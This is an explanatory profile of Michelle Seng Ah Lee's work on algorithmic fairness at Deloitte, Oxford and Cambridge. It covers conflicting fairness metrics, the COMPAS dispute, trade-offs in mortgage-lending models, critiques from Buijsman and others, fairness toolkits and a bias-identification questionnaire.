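# Michelle Seng Ah Lee: work on algorithmic fairness and AI risk at Deloitte and Cambridge

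## Early career at Deloitte and the problem of defining fairness, 2014 to 2019

Michelle Seng Ah Lee is a data scientist who has advised companies on the risks of artificial intelligence at the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte UK. She has a doctorate in computer science from the University of Cambridge. She studies algorithmic fairness, or how to tell whether a model that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or an insurance policy treats some groups of people worse than others, and what to do if it does. Lee has written about this while building tools for Deloitte's clients, and much of her work concerns the problems companies face when they try to apply academic definitions of fairness. Lawmakers have not settled the matter either. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the legal landscape for AI "patchy and confused"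 and found the risks particularly acute for Black and minority ethnic people.

### Consulting and charity work

Lee graduated from Stanford University in 2014, having taken courses in statistics, computer science, behavioural economics, public policy and cognitive science. She recalled in DataKind UK's interview *Committee member Michelle Lee* that summer internships in academia, finance and technology had convinced her that none of those was the right path. She joined Deloitte in Boston as a strategy consultant. The job did not always let her work with data, so in the same year she volunteered for DataKind, a charity that lends data scientists to other non-profit organisations. Her first project there, with the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, mined large criminal justice datasets for patterns among repeat offenders. Lee travelled to New York every Sunday to work on it, and she said in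 the interview that it had done more for her data science career than anything else.

Lee moved into risk partly by accident. When she decided to go to London, a Deloitte partner recommended her to the firm's AI and data science team, which was part of its Risk Analytics practice. AI Summit London's speaker biography, *Michelle Lee*, dates the move to 2015, but Lee gave 2016 in the DataKind interview. Deloitte's staff profile, *Women in Risk Advisory*, dates only her decision to 2015, so an arrival in 2016 would be consistent with both the profile and the interview.

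Lee's projects at Deloitte have included a chatbot for risk teams, a scheduling tool for a hospital and a neural network that picked promising sites for a cash machine operator. She reused ideas between this work and her charity projects. At a DataKind event she helped forecast demand for elderly care in British local authorities, then sold a similar project to an American investor in care homes. A model that forecast cash machine transactions gave her the idea for a project with Depaul UK, a charity for homeless young people.

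Depaul wanted to know where to expand Nightstop, which finds young people a bed for the night in a volunteer's home. The Risk Analytics team worked on the problem for five weeks without charge. According to Deloitte's *Stories of our impact*, the team combined government figures, Depaul's records and information from charity websites, scored each local authority on how feasible a new service would be, and put the results on an interactive heat map. The team found that Manchester was the area most in need. According to Deloitte's *A sleeping partner*, the data helped Depaul win government funding, and the Manchester service opened in November 2017.

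Deloitte UK was one of five nominees for the 2018 DatSci award for social impact, an Irish data science prize, but the National Biodiversity Data Centre won (Irish Tech News, 2018). The longer of Deloitte's two profiles of Lee wrongly says the project won. The shorter, *Michelle Seng Ah Lee*, says only that it placed in the top five.

Lee began working on fairness in 2018, when she was building the first version of Deloitte's fairness toolkit. Such toolkits are software that computes measures of fairness and often offers methods to reduce bias. She found that much of the academic work on fairness did not fit real applications, and she began to write about how to approach fairness in practice. She cut her hours at Deloitte and enrolled in a master's degree in social data science at the Oxford Internet Institute, part of the University of Oxford. There she also worked as a research assistant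 in the Digital Ethics Lab under the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

### What the metrics measure

Laws such as Britain's Equality Act 2010 forbid discrimination based on certain personal characteristics, including race and sex, which researchers call protected attributes. A lender can delete these attributes from its data, but a model may still pick them up through a proxy, a variable that correlates with a protected attribute, as a postcode can with ethnicity. *Bias Mitigation Methods* (Waller, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024), a paper Lee co-wrote, gives the example of recruitment, where years of experience correlate with age, so a hiring model with no field for age can still discriminate by age.

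Since deleting a column is no guarantee, researchers look at the decisions themselves. A fairness metric is a formula that measures how differently a model treats groups or similar individuals. For a loan, let A be the protected attribute (0 for one group, 1 for the other), let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay, and let Ŷ be 1 if the lender approves the loan. Demographic parity is the condition that each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate:

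P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equal opportunity compares only the qualified applicants, here the people who would repay. It holds when the lender accepts the same share of them in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Suppose that 100 people in each of two groups apply for a loan, and that 80 in the first group and 50 in the second would repay. A lender with a perfect model approves exactly those people. Every applicant who would repay gets a loan, so equal opportunity holds, but demographic parity fails because the approval rates are 80 and 50 per cent.

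Suppose the lender keeps the total at 130 loans but approves 65 people in each group. Demographic parity now holds, but even with perfect foresight, the lender must refuse 15 good borrowers in the first group and lend to 15 people in the second who will default. Equal opportunity fails, since 81 per cent of the qualified applicants in the first group get a loan (65 of 80), compared with all 50 in the second. The lender could satisfy both conditions by approving 80 people in each group, but 30 of those in the second would default. It isn't clear that this would help the second group, since a person who defaults ends up with a debt and a damaged credit record.

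In 2024, Waller and colleagues described the rate behind equal opportunity as correct approvals divided by all approvals. The standard definition, which Lee's 2019 paper uses, divides correct approvals by all qualified applicants. With 65 loans in each group, the standard definition gives 81 per cent for the first group and 100 per cent for the second, so the first group has grounds for complaint. The 2024 wording gives 100 per cent for the first and 77 per cent (50 of 65) for the second, which reverses the order.

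### The COMPAS dispute

Lee's illustration of the conflict, in University of Cambridge's *Understanding 'fairness' in machine learning algorithms*, a profile from her time as a doctoral student, comes from the American courts. COMPAS is a commercial product, made by the company Northpointe, that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County in Florida, where judges used them in deciding whom to release before trial, and matched them to later criminal records. It counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, and any score above 4 as a rating of higher risk. These are the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*:

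| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, rated low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, rated higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, rated low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, rated higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |

ProPublica based its charge on the false positive rate, the share of truly negative cases that a model wrongly labels positive. Here, a positive label means a rating of higher risk. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 805 of 1,795 black defendants (45 per cent) were rated higher risk, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants (23 per cent). The opposite error favoured white defendants, as 48 per cent of those who reoffended had a low rating, compared with 28 per cent of black defendants who reoffended.

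Northpointe responded with a different measure, the share of people rated higher-risk who went on to reoffend. It was about the same whatever their race, and ProPublica's own counts roughly support this, at 63 per cent for black defendants and 59 per cent for white. A judge can therefore read a given rating in much the same way for either group.

Both sides had calculated correctly. Their results differed because 51 per cent of the black defendants in the table reoffended, compared with 39 per cent of the white defendants. Suppose COMPAS had worked exactly as well for white defendants as for black ones, in the sense that it caught 72 per cent of reoffenders and 63 per cent of its higher-risk ratings proved correct. It would then have flagged about 696 of the 966 white reoffenders. For 63 per cent of the flags to be correct, it would also have had to flag about 409 white defendants who did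 not reoffend. That makes a false positive rate of 27 per cent, still far below the 45 per cent for black defendants. The difference in reoffending rates is enough to produce that gap, even without any bias in the software.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) gives the general proof. A score is calibrated if people who receive the same score are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group. With a calibrated score, two groups cannot also have the same average score both among people who reoffend and among people who do not, unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or the predictions are perfect.

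Lee put the point more bluntly to Cambridge, saying that "it is mathematically impossible to meet both objectives at the same time." Taken literally, this is slightly too strong. When one group reoffends more than the other, the ratings cannot be equally reliable for both groups and also have equal rates of both false positives and false negatives. But a designer could keep the ratings equally reliable and match the false positive rates, though only by catching a smaller share of the reoffenders in the group that reoffends more.

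Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an error in ProPublica's data processing that had raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. Correcting it changes the reliability figures and would change the 27 per cent above, but it barely affects the false positive rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains. A more serious concern is that the data use arrests to measure reoffending. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, the difference in recorded reoffending rates is partly due to discrimination, and no formula that treats those records as accurate can detect it.

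### Context-conscious fairness

Lee's first paper on the subject, *Context-conscious fairness in using machine learning to make decisions* (Lee, 2019), reflects that worry. Lee takes lending as the test case and argues that no single definition of fairness can serve for every use of a model. The essay was a winner in a student contest run by ACM SIGAI, the Association for Computing Machinery's artificial intelligence group, which printed it in its newsletter, *AI Matters*.

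Lee starts with the case for leaving an accurate model alone. If minority borrowers really are riskier, a lender that predicts default more accurately raises overall welfare, and unequal approvals reflect unequal risk. She replies that discrimination in other markets, especially employment, may have made those borrowers' incomes more volatile. A lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so no real lender has numbers like the 80 and the 50 in the example above. These gaps in the data are likely to be worst for groups that lenders have long turned away.

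She then goes through three metrics, tying each to an ethical or philosophical theory and saying where it breaks down. Demographic parity belongs with strict egalitarianism. Lee objects that income differs between racial groups and has a real bearing on credit risk, so enforcing equal approval rates would give credit to people who cannot afford it. Equal opportunity she links to John Rawls, whose theory of justice gives priority to the worst-off. The metric's weakness is that it takes the recorded outcomes as given: if past discrimination is the reason only 50 people in the second group would repay, a lender who approves exactly those 50 still passes. (The link to Rawls is loose. Lee cites his difference principle, which concerns the worst-off, but Rawls treats equality of opportunity as a separate requirement.)

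The third metric, counterfactual fairness, holds when a person would get the same decision in an imagined world where he or she belonged to a different group. Write X for the applicant's other recorded features and U for unobserved background factors, and the condition is

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

where the arrow means setting the protected attribute to a chosen value and letting the consequences follow. To compute this, the lender needs a model of what causes what. Lee doubts that anyone can build a credible one for credit, because it would have to separate the effect of race from that of schooling, job and neighbourhood, each of which race may itself have influenced.

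These objections are in tension. Lee treats income as a legitimate ground for a decision, and more than a proxy, when she objects to demographic parity, but she points out that discrimination may have shaped a person's income when she objects to the other two metrics. Both points can be true, and a lender still has to decide whether to use income.

Lee proposes comparing candidate models instead of looking for the right definition of fairness. A lender would order the models from simplest to most complex and compare each one's aggregate benefit, such as how many more people get credit, with its harm to protected groups. She cites research by Fuster and colleagues on US mortgages, in which better prediction widened access to credit overall, but the people who lost out were disproportionately from minority groups. The comparison should also include whatever the lender would otherwise use, since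 human judgement has a poor record too. In one hiring field experiment she cites, applicants with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with black-sounding names.

Lee's second trade-off is between accuracy and interpretability, and it affects which data a model may use. She reads British and American court decisions as making a practice with a discriminatory effect unlawful, whatever its intent, unless a legitimate business need justifies it. A lender may therefore keep a variable that correlates with race if it is strongly enough connected to repayment. For mortgages and current accounts, which people can hardly do without, Lee would want each variable to have an intelligible link to the outcome, not just a statistical correlation. The test could be looser for a premium credit card.

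This approach is much closer to how a bank chooses a model than a single pass mark would be, and it makes explicit a choice that would otherwise go unnoticed in a toolkit's default metric. It also leaves that choice to the lender. Lee wants decision-makers to find the trade-off with which they are "most comfortable", but they work for the company that profits from the loans, and the applicants who lose out have no say. She does give policymakers a role in limiting the data and models that firms may use for essential products, but she doesn't say how much harm to a protected group would be too much.

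The 2019 paper contains no experiment. Its chart of benefit against harm is a sketch, and Lee says two assumptions behind it need testing: that more complex models bring more aggregate benefit, and that this benefit comes at the protected group's expense. She and Floridi later tried the comparison on American mortgage data.

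## Work with Luciano Floridi on fairness trade-offs in lending, 2019 to 2021

*Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending* (Lee and Floridi, 2020) used American mortgage records to fill in a chart that Lee's 2019 essay had presented without data. It plotted each model's benefit to lending as a whole against its effect on black applicants. The paper is in the 2021 volume of the journal *Minds and Machines*. Lee was by then a doctoral student at Cambridge and a part-time manager in Deloitte's Risk Analytics practice. She and Floridi wanted to show how a lender could compare models. They did not try to find out whether American lenders discriminate, because the public records leave out too much to settle that.

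### The case against a pass mark

Fairness toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360 compute several metrics and pass a model if the gap between groups stays under a threshold such as 10 per cent. Lee and Floridi consider these thresholds arbitrary, because nobody has worked out what a gap of that size does to borrowers.

The metrics also conflict. When Lee and Floridi replaced a simple model with a more complex one, the gap in predictive parity shrank by 30 percentage points, but the gap in negative class balance grew by 15 points. Predictive parity means that predictions are equally reliable for each group, which was Northpointe's defence of COMPAS. Negative class balance means that defaulters get the same average score whatever their race. It is hard to judge this trade-off without knowing what either number means for an applicant.

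Under the US employment regulator's test, one group's success rate should be at least 80 per cent of another's. In Lee and Floridi's sample, lenders had approved 29 per cent of black applicants and 52 per cent of white ones, a ratio of 56 per cent. The sample exaggerates the shortfall because Lee and Floridi drew equal numbers of approved and denied applications, whereas lenders approved 75.6 per cent in the full data. Weighting the sample back to that rate gives approval rates of roughly 56 and 77 per cent. The ratio is then about 72 per cent, still below the 80 per cent threshold but much closer to it.

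Their deeper objection, which extends Lee's 2019 criticism of equal opportunity, is that no metric of this kind can detect bias already in the records. They add that the bias may run in either direction. Lenders may overestimate the risk of black borrowers if they advertise little in black neighbourhoods, but underestimate it if the records don't show how unstable those borrowers' incomes are.

### Data, models and results

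The records come from the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which makes most American lenders report their mortgage applications, including the applicant's race and sex. Lee and Floridi took 50,000 approved and 50,000 denied applications from 2011, all from black or non-Hispanic white applicants. They trained five common types of model to predict the lender's decision:

- logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds them up
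- k-nearest neighbours, which copies the majority decision among the five most similar applications
- a decision tree (CART), which asks a series of yes-or-no questions
- naive Bayes, which combines the features as if they were independent of each other
- random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees

They left out race, sex and the minority share of the neighbourhood, since American law forbids lenders to use race in credit decisions.

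The public data contain no credit scores and no record of who defaulted. Lee and Floridi therefore assumed that every approved loan was repaid in full and that every denied applicant would have defaulted. They then imagined a single lender with $1 billion, which lends to the safest-looking applicants first until the money runs out. Their measure of financial inclusion is the expected value of its loans:

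expected value = accuracy of the model × amount lent

A model that is 60 per cent accurate scores $600 million, or 4,000 loans at the median size of $150,000. The measure of harm is simpler, being the share of black applicants whom the model denies. Lee and Floridi spell out two of the comparisons on their chart:

| Change of model | Expected value of loans | Denial rate for black applicants |
|---|---|---|
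| Naive Bayes to random forest | up $55.27 million (368 median loans) | down 10.7 points |
| Logistic regression to decision tree | up $15.6 million (103 median loans) | up 3.8 points |

On these two measures, a lender has no reason to choose naive Bayes over random forest. Choosing between logistic regression and the decision tree means trading one measure against the other, and Lee and Floridi leave that choice to the lender. The more accurate models generally denied more black applicants, as Lee had guessed in 2019. Naive Bayes was the exception, and Lee and Floridi suspect that it relied too heavily on proxies for race.

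The measure of harm is easy to understand, but the measure of inclusion is weak. Every model lends the same billion, so a higher score means that more of the money is repaid, not that more people get loans. Lee and Floridi reason that a lender with fewer losses can lend more, but they don't calculate the extra lending. Accuracy also counts correct refusals, although repayment depends only on the loans the lender makes. The most serious problem is that accuracy here means agreement with the lenders of 2011. If those lenders were prejudiced, a model would score higher on "inclusion" by copying them. Lee and Floridi call the definition rough and say that others can replace their assumptions.

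Their work on proxies is stronger. They used the same features to predict an applicant's race and found that almost all of them were related to it. Loan type stood out. For an otherwise typical applicant, the estimated chance of being black was 36 per cent with a loan insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) and 19 per cent without one. These loans cost more, and applicants who sought them were less likely to get approval. But an earlier study of how lenders treated similar customers of different races had found that they more often encouraged minority borrowers to consider FHA loans. Loan type therefore partly reflects risk and partly reflects how the lender's own staff behaved. Lee and Floridi doubt that a statistical correction can separate the two, and they tell lenders to review why staff recommend these loans.

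They also tried putting race back into the data. The random forest (p = 0.003) and decision tree (p = 0.04) became more accurate, naive Bayes (p = 0.0002) became less accurate, and the other two models showed no significant change. Denial rates for black applicants tended to rise slightly. The choice of model made a much bigger difference, so a rule against using race offers little protection by itself.

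Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, repeated the exercise with 2021 data for the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organisation. They found these gaps between white and black applicants, in percentage points:

| Model | Equal opportunity | False positive rate | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 10 | 18 |
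| K-nearest neighbours | 5 | 4 | 19 |
| Decision tree | 11 | 17 | 14 |
| Naive Bayes | 14 | 5 | 18 |
| Random forest | 24 | 43 | 3 |

A toolkit with a 10 per cent threshold would pass k-nearest neighbours on equal opportunity and false positives but fail it on predictive parity, and would do the reverse for random forest.

(The equal opportunity column needs some caution. Both papers count a default or denial as the positive outcome, so a false positive is a good borrower turned away. Lee and Floridi define equal opportunity in words as an equal chance of approval for creditworthy people, but then equate it with equal false negative rates. With their labels, that compares people who go on to default.)

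The method could be applied to the new data, but the models ranked differently. Random forest, which had beaten naive Bayes on both measures, still had a higher expected value but now denied more black applicants. Adding race often lowered the denial rate for black applicants, whereas in the 2011 data it had tended to raise it. A lender would have to redo the comparison on its own applicants, preferably with better models. Even random forest, the most accurate, had a median accuracy of just over 67 per cent on a sample where guessing would give 50.

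### Key ethics indicators

Lee, Floridi and Singh (2020) turned the mortgage exercise into a general procedure in *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness*, which the journal *AI and Ethics* published in 2021. Jatinder Singh was one of Lee's doctoral supervisors. The paper proposes key ethics indicators, by analogy with the key performance indicators that companies already use. Each indicator measures an ethical goal, such as access to loans, and is chosen for one particular use of a model.

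The paper's definition of ethics comes from Floridi's earlier work with Josh Cowls. It has five parts: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice, and explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and who is responsible for it. Fairness metrics cover only part of justice. Floridi also wrote a law journal article with Lee and Alexander Denev.

The paper draws on a range of philosophical views about which inequalities are acceptable. Formal equality of opportunity requires only that anyone may apply for a loan. Luck egalitarians object to disadvantages that people did not choose, while others ask only that everyone has enough. The paper also refines Lee's earlier use of Rawls by linking the equal opportunity metric to his principle of fair equality of opportunity instead of his concern for the worst-off.

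Lee and colleagues draw on welfare economics to warn that a fairer-looking model can leave people worse off, as when equal approval rates lead to more defaults. They also draw on the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who argues that people deserve fresh starts. Most people accept that many missed payments disappear from American credit reports after seven years, even though this makes predictions less accurate. Lee and colleagues also give an example about privacy. Some lenders score people with no credit history by their web browsing or location, so people already shut out of banking have to reveal more about themselves than everyone else.

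The procedure has six steps. In *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* the lending case runs roughly as follows:

1. Define ethical success. A good credit model predicts affordability accurately, which spares both sides an expensive default. It also widens access for disadvantaged borrowers and respects their privacy.
2. Identify the layers of inequality that affect the outcome. These may be natural, such as a disability from birth, or lie in family wealth, talent, preferences or treatment by others. A lender may decide that income is relevant even though family wealth helped to shape it.
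3. Identify the layers of bias that enter as the developer builds the model. If a lender rarely advertises in minority neighbourhoods, for instance, its data will contain few people from them.
4. Choose how to mitigate these problems, preferably at the source. The lender could advertise more widely, set rules for when staff recommend each type of loan, or find a variable that measures unstable income directly.
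5. Quantify the objectives, build several models and calculate the trade-offs. Here inclusion is the total expected value of loans under each model, and minority access is the denial rate for black applicants.
6. Select the model that best fits the decision-maker's values, and keep a record of the reasons.

Sorting the inequalities in step 2 is hard because the same variable can belong to several layers at once. Spelling mistakes in loan applications are an example. In a short paper, *Spelling Errors and Non-Standard Language in Peer-to-Peer Loan Applications*, Lee and Singh (2021) studied how such mistakes relate to the borrower's probability of default. Other research, *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, links spelling and grammar errors to rejection. A mistake could be a sign of carelessness, which might matter to a lender, but it could also come from dyslexia, poor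 schooling or writing in a second language. A lender can't separate carelessness from these other causes.

Lee and colleagues insist that developers take part in these decisions instead of leaving them to managers or regulators, because the decisions affect which features and performance measures developers use. But their own example names three goals in step 1 and measures only two in step 5, leaving out privacy. Steps 2 to 4 do not affect the numbers in its chart, which come straight from the mortgage study.

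### Buijsman's objection

The philosopher Stefan Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, objects that the procedure gives little guidance on step 6. The procedure includes a survey of the philosophical positions but no choice between them, so a lender that has followed every step still doesn't know whether 103 more loans are worth a 3.8-point rise in denials. Buijsman thinks a useful theory should provide a reasoned choice of one option.

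Buijsman bases his own theory on Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. In his view, a developer should first ask which kind of error does the most harm to the people affected, and choose a fairness metric that tracks it. He thinks the most harmful error in lending is approving someone who can't repay, and in medical diagnosis he expects it to be missing an illness. When fairness and accuracy conflict, the developer should choose the model that leaves the worst-off with the highest absolute level of welfare. The worst-off include poor people in general, whether or not they share a protected attribute. For jobs and education, Rawls requires fair equality of opportunity, so Buijsman would accept some loss of accuracy to bring selection rates closer together.

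Buijsman applies the rule to a mortgage experiment by Zou and Khern-am-nuai. A fairness correction raised the number of successful black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494, while their average loan fell from $258,280 to $163,820. Total lending to black applicants therefore rose by about $827 million (Buijsman says $1,273 million), more than the $740 million that other applicants lost. But the rate of approvals for people who would not repay rose by 362 per cent. Buijsman finds it plausible that the defaults left black applicants worse off on balance, in which case the difference principle favours the original model.

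This leads him to call the lending indicators "the wrong ones" from a Rawlsian point of view. A model could approve many loans, including many to black applicants, and still ruin the people who received them. He slightly misdescribes the first indicator, which does discount the loans for the model's errors. But his criticism stands, because the discount applies to the whole portfolio and does not show who defaults.

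From the start, Lee instead wanted managers to see the values behind a model so that they could decide which trade-offs to make. In her University of Cambridge profile, she imagines telling an insurer's executives, "These are your options." One option might make insurance cheaper overall but have consequences for certain groups, and she would explain both effects and ways to address the risk. On this view, the omission at step 6 is deliberate.

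That is a fair reply to the complaint that the procedure is unfinished, since companies disagree about values and few would use a method that required them to accept Rawls. It answers the demand for reasons less well, because a lender that always takes the most profitable model can complete all six steps and record that profit was its priority. The record would help a regulator or a court challenge the decision only if they saw it and had a standard of their own to apply. Lee and Floridi accept part of this in the mortgage paper, where they say that policy would have to consider the aims of customers and regulators as well as the lender's.

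But Buijsman's rule is hard to apply to the same case. To choose between logistic regression and the decision tree, he would need to know whether the extra black applicants whom the tree denies would have repaid. Denial hurts those who would have repaid, but may spare the others a debt they couldn't afford. The mortgage data contain no defaults, and Buijsman concedes that developers will often lack this kind of information. Lee's method can accommodate his best point anyway, since a lender with repayment records could add an indicator for defaults among black borrowers.

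### Correcting the data instead

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) argue in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* that the trade-offs come from measuring fairness and accuracy on biased data. They imagine a world in which race has no causal effect on the outcome, either directly or through a factor such as debt. Both groups would then have the same rate of good outcomes, which is one of the exceptions to the proof that fairness metrics conflict. A model trained on data from that world could satisfy all the usual metrics and still be accurate.

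Nobody has such data, so Leininger and colleagues approximate it. One of their methods replaces each black applicant's value with that of a white applicant of the same rank. For example, someone with the median debt among black applicants is assigned the median debt among white applicants. The correction also applies to the outcome.

They tested this on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022, where lenders had approved 67.9 per cent of white applicants and 48.6 per cent of black ones. On a scale where 1 means no gap between the groups, a model trained on the original data scored between 0.81 and 0.89 on four fairness metrics, which rose to between 0.975 and 0.994 with corrected data. The chance that a model would rank an approved application above a denied one fell only slightly, from 0.716 to about 0.713.

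These numbers are impressive, but the second set measures success in the corrected world, not the real one in which borrowers have to repay their loans. Leininger and colleagues say that equal rates are justified if the real differences come entirely from past discrimination and biased data collection. Lee, Floridi and Singh doubt that anyone can isolate the effect of discrimination on something like income. Even if discrimination explained the whole difference, a person whose income is lower because of it would still have less money for the mortgage. Leininger and colleagues mention a version of the corrected world that keeps some effects of race if people judge them acceptable, but someone would have to decide which ones, as in step 2 of Lee's procedure.

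Whether the correction helps black applicants depends on why lenders turned them down. If lenders were refusing people who would have repaid, a corrected model could find good borrowers the old one missed. If the applicants couldn't afford the loans, the corrected model would lead some of them into default. The Wisconsin data record approvals but not repayments, so they can't show which would happen.

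## Doctoral research at Cambridge on detecting bias in practice, 2019 to 2023

For her doctorate at Cambridge, Lee studied how developers can catch problems like the missing repayments in the Wisconsin data, and whether the available software helps them. She belonged to the Compliant and Accountable Systems Group in the Department of Computer Science and Technology, where she worked with computer scientists and lawyers. Jatinder Singh and Jon Crowcroft supervised her, although the university's record of the thesis lists only Singh. The insurer Aviva and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, sponsored the research.

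### The thesis

Lee's thesis, *Context-conscious fairness throughout the machine learning lifecycle*, dates from September 2022. She argues that researchers have too often treated unfairness as an error to fix and measured it as a model's distance from a formula for equality. They have proposed dozens of such formulas, many of which conflict mathematically or morally, and toolkit developers have implemented the narrow technical ones in software. Lee wants developers to consider fairness throughout a model's life, using methods that suit its purpose.

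In the abstract, Lee names the phases of that life in two different ways. She first lists them as design, build, test and monitor, but then describes proposals for design, test, deploy and monitor:

- **Design:** define fairness by working out the main ethical and practical trade-offs, as the key ethics indicators do.
- **Test:** identify and measure the risks of unintended bias.
- **Deploy:** choose a remedy that suits the source of the unfairness.
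- **Monitor:** keep checking fairness while the model is in use, and adjust the model when its assumptions or incoming data change.

The deployment step depends heavily on the testing step, because the same gap can have different causes. Suppose two lenders each find a 10-point gap in approval rates. A fairness metric gives both the same number, but better forms would help only the lender whose gap comes from branches recording some applicants' incomes carelessly. The other lender's gap comes from real differences in applicants' incomes.

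### What practitioners wanted from toolkits

Lee had built a fairness toolkit at Deloitte before she and Singh compared six prominent open-source toolkits, including IBM's AI Fairness 360 and Google's What-If Tool, with what practitioners needed. They published the results at CHI 2021, a human-computer interaction conference. In a talk on the study, *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Lee (2021) said that researchers had paid little attention to how the toolkits differed or whether they suited commercial use.

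The study began with a focus group that helped identify the best-known toolkits. Lee and Singh then reviewed the six side by side, interviewed practitioners who had dealt with fairness problems, and ran an anonymous survey to check the results with more people. In a later paper, they summarised practitioners' main complaints, which were that the toolkits were hard to understand and adapt to their own uses, covered only part of the development process, and left people unsure what to do about any bias they found.

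Thirunahari's class slides on the study, *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, list more specific gaps. Users got little guidance on choosing a metric, and they needed help explaining the results to colleagues without technical training. Some results overwhelmed people with information, while others were too simple. The slides also quote Lee and Singh's warning that a poorly designed toolkit could "engender false confidence in flawed algorithms". For instance, if a model passes on one metric and fails on another, a user who doesn't know why the results differ could report only the pass.

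*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022), which Lee and Singh co-wrote, reports a study in which industry practitioners thought aloud while learning and using existing toolkits. The researchers could see where participants got stuck, whereas interviews rely on memory and may miss mistakes that people never noticed. The team then used an anonymous online survey to explore whether the findings held more generally. They concluded that toolkits should do more to help practitioners fit fairness work to its context and discuss it with colleagues. The study supports the earlier complaints with better evidence, though working with a researcher present is still easier than working on a project with a deadline and a sceptical manager.

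The findings about the six toolkits describe the software of 2021. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) identified 50 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, but this doesn't show how much the field has grown, because Lee and Singh picked six prominent toolkits and didn't try to find them all. Some of the 50 projects were much better maintained than others, and a company that builds its checks around an abandoned project will have to maintain the code itself. *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects* (2025) still treats the 2021 comparison as a significant contribution, but notes that the comparison offers no explicit system for classifying tools.

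*Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists 16 measures of fair outcomes, 13 of which are defined for one protected attribute at a time. Such measures can miss disparities between groups defined by more than one attribute. Suppose a lender gets equal numbers of applications from black men, black women, white men and white women. It approves 70 per cent of the black men and white women, but 50 per cent of the black women and white men. Each race and each sex then has an approval rate of 60 per cent, so separate checks on race and sex would find no disparity.

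Bian and You also report that other researchers have told them, in conversation and in peer review, that social considerations are not a computer scientist's job. This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that the attitude Lee criticised in 2022 had not gone away. Bian and You want better-defined measures as well as more attention to society, while Lee doubts that any formula can settle what is fair.

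### A questionnaire for finding bias

In *Risk Identification Questionnaire for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2021), Lee and Singh tried to fill one of the gaps practitioners had described. They started from ISO 31000, an international standard that companies use to manage risks of all kinds. It has separate steps for identifying a risk, analysing it, assessing its impact and reducing it. Lee and Singh matched existing fairness tools to these steps. Toolkits, for instance, help analyse risks, and techniques for adjusting a model help reduce them. But they found no practical tool for identifying sources of bias, although other researchers had published lists of possible sources.

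One such list, by Harini Suresh and John Guttag, has six types of bias, each linked to a stage of development. Lee and Singh wrote a section of questions for each type, after an opening section on the purpose of the model and the good or harm it might do. A "yes" to a question in the later sections indicates a risk that needs further analysis. These are three of the questions, with the reasons they matter:

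- "Are any of the recorded features affected by human judgment?" An interviewer's score for a job candidate is an example. The model will treat the score as a fact about the candidate, even if it partly reflects the interviewer's prejudice.
- "Is any ground truth of actual outcomes unknown?" Lee had raised this problem in 2019 for the applicants a lender refuses.
- Does the measurement process differ between groups? Uneven policing, which may distort the COMPAS data, is an example.

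Lee and Singh tried the questionnaire with the developer of a model that predicts insurance fraud. The developer answered without their help, and they then suggested what the company could do:

| Type of bias | What the developer reported | What Lee and Singh suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | People often accuse those who look for crime of racial or religious bias | Compare the model's performance across racial and religious groups, or across regions if those data are missing |
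| Representation | Claim handlers enter most of the data, and may record worse data for claimants with poor English | Retrain staff or hire people who speak other languages |
| Measurement | Geographical patterns may act as proxies for race or nationality | Check the patterns for correlations with race and religion |
| Aggregation | One model may cover several types of fraud with different causes | Consider building separate models |
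| Evaluation | The main metric can reward flagging unusual claims instead of fraudulent ones | Use several metrics that reflect the company's practical and ethical goals |
| Deployment | Investigators' decisions feed back into the model, along with any bias they have | Review whether the feedback reinforces that bias |

The most troubling answer, about unknown outcomes, was that the company labels every uninvestigated claim as honest. If its investigators look mainly at claims from one district, they will find some fraud there, while the company will record uninvestigated fraud elsewhere as honest claims. Investigators who follow a model trained on those records will return to the same district, and the model will test well because the test data contain the same mistake. A toolkit would miss this because it compares predictions with the recorded labels.

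The developer also said that proven fraud rarely exceeds 2 per cent of claims. At that rate, a group with 300 claims would have about six proven frauds, far too few to compare reliably how often the model misses fraud in that group with how often it does in other groups.

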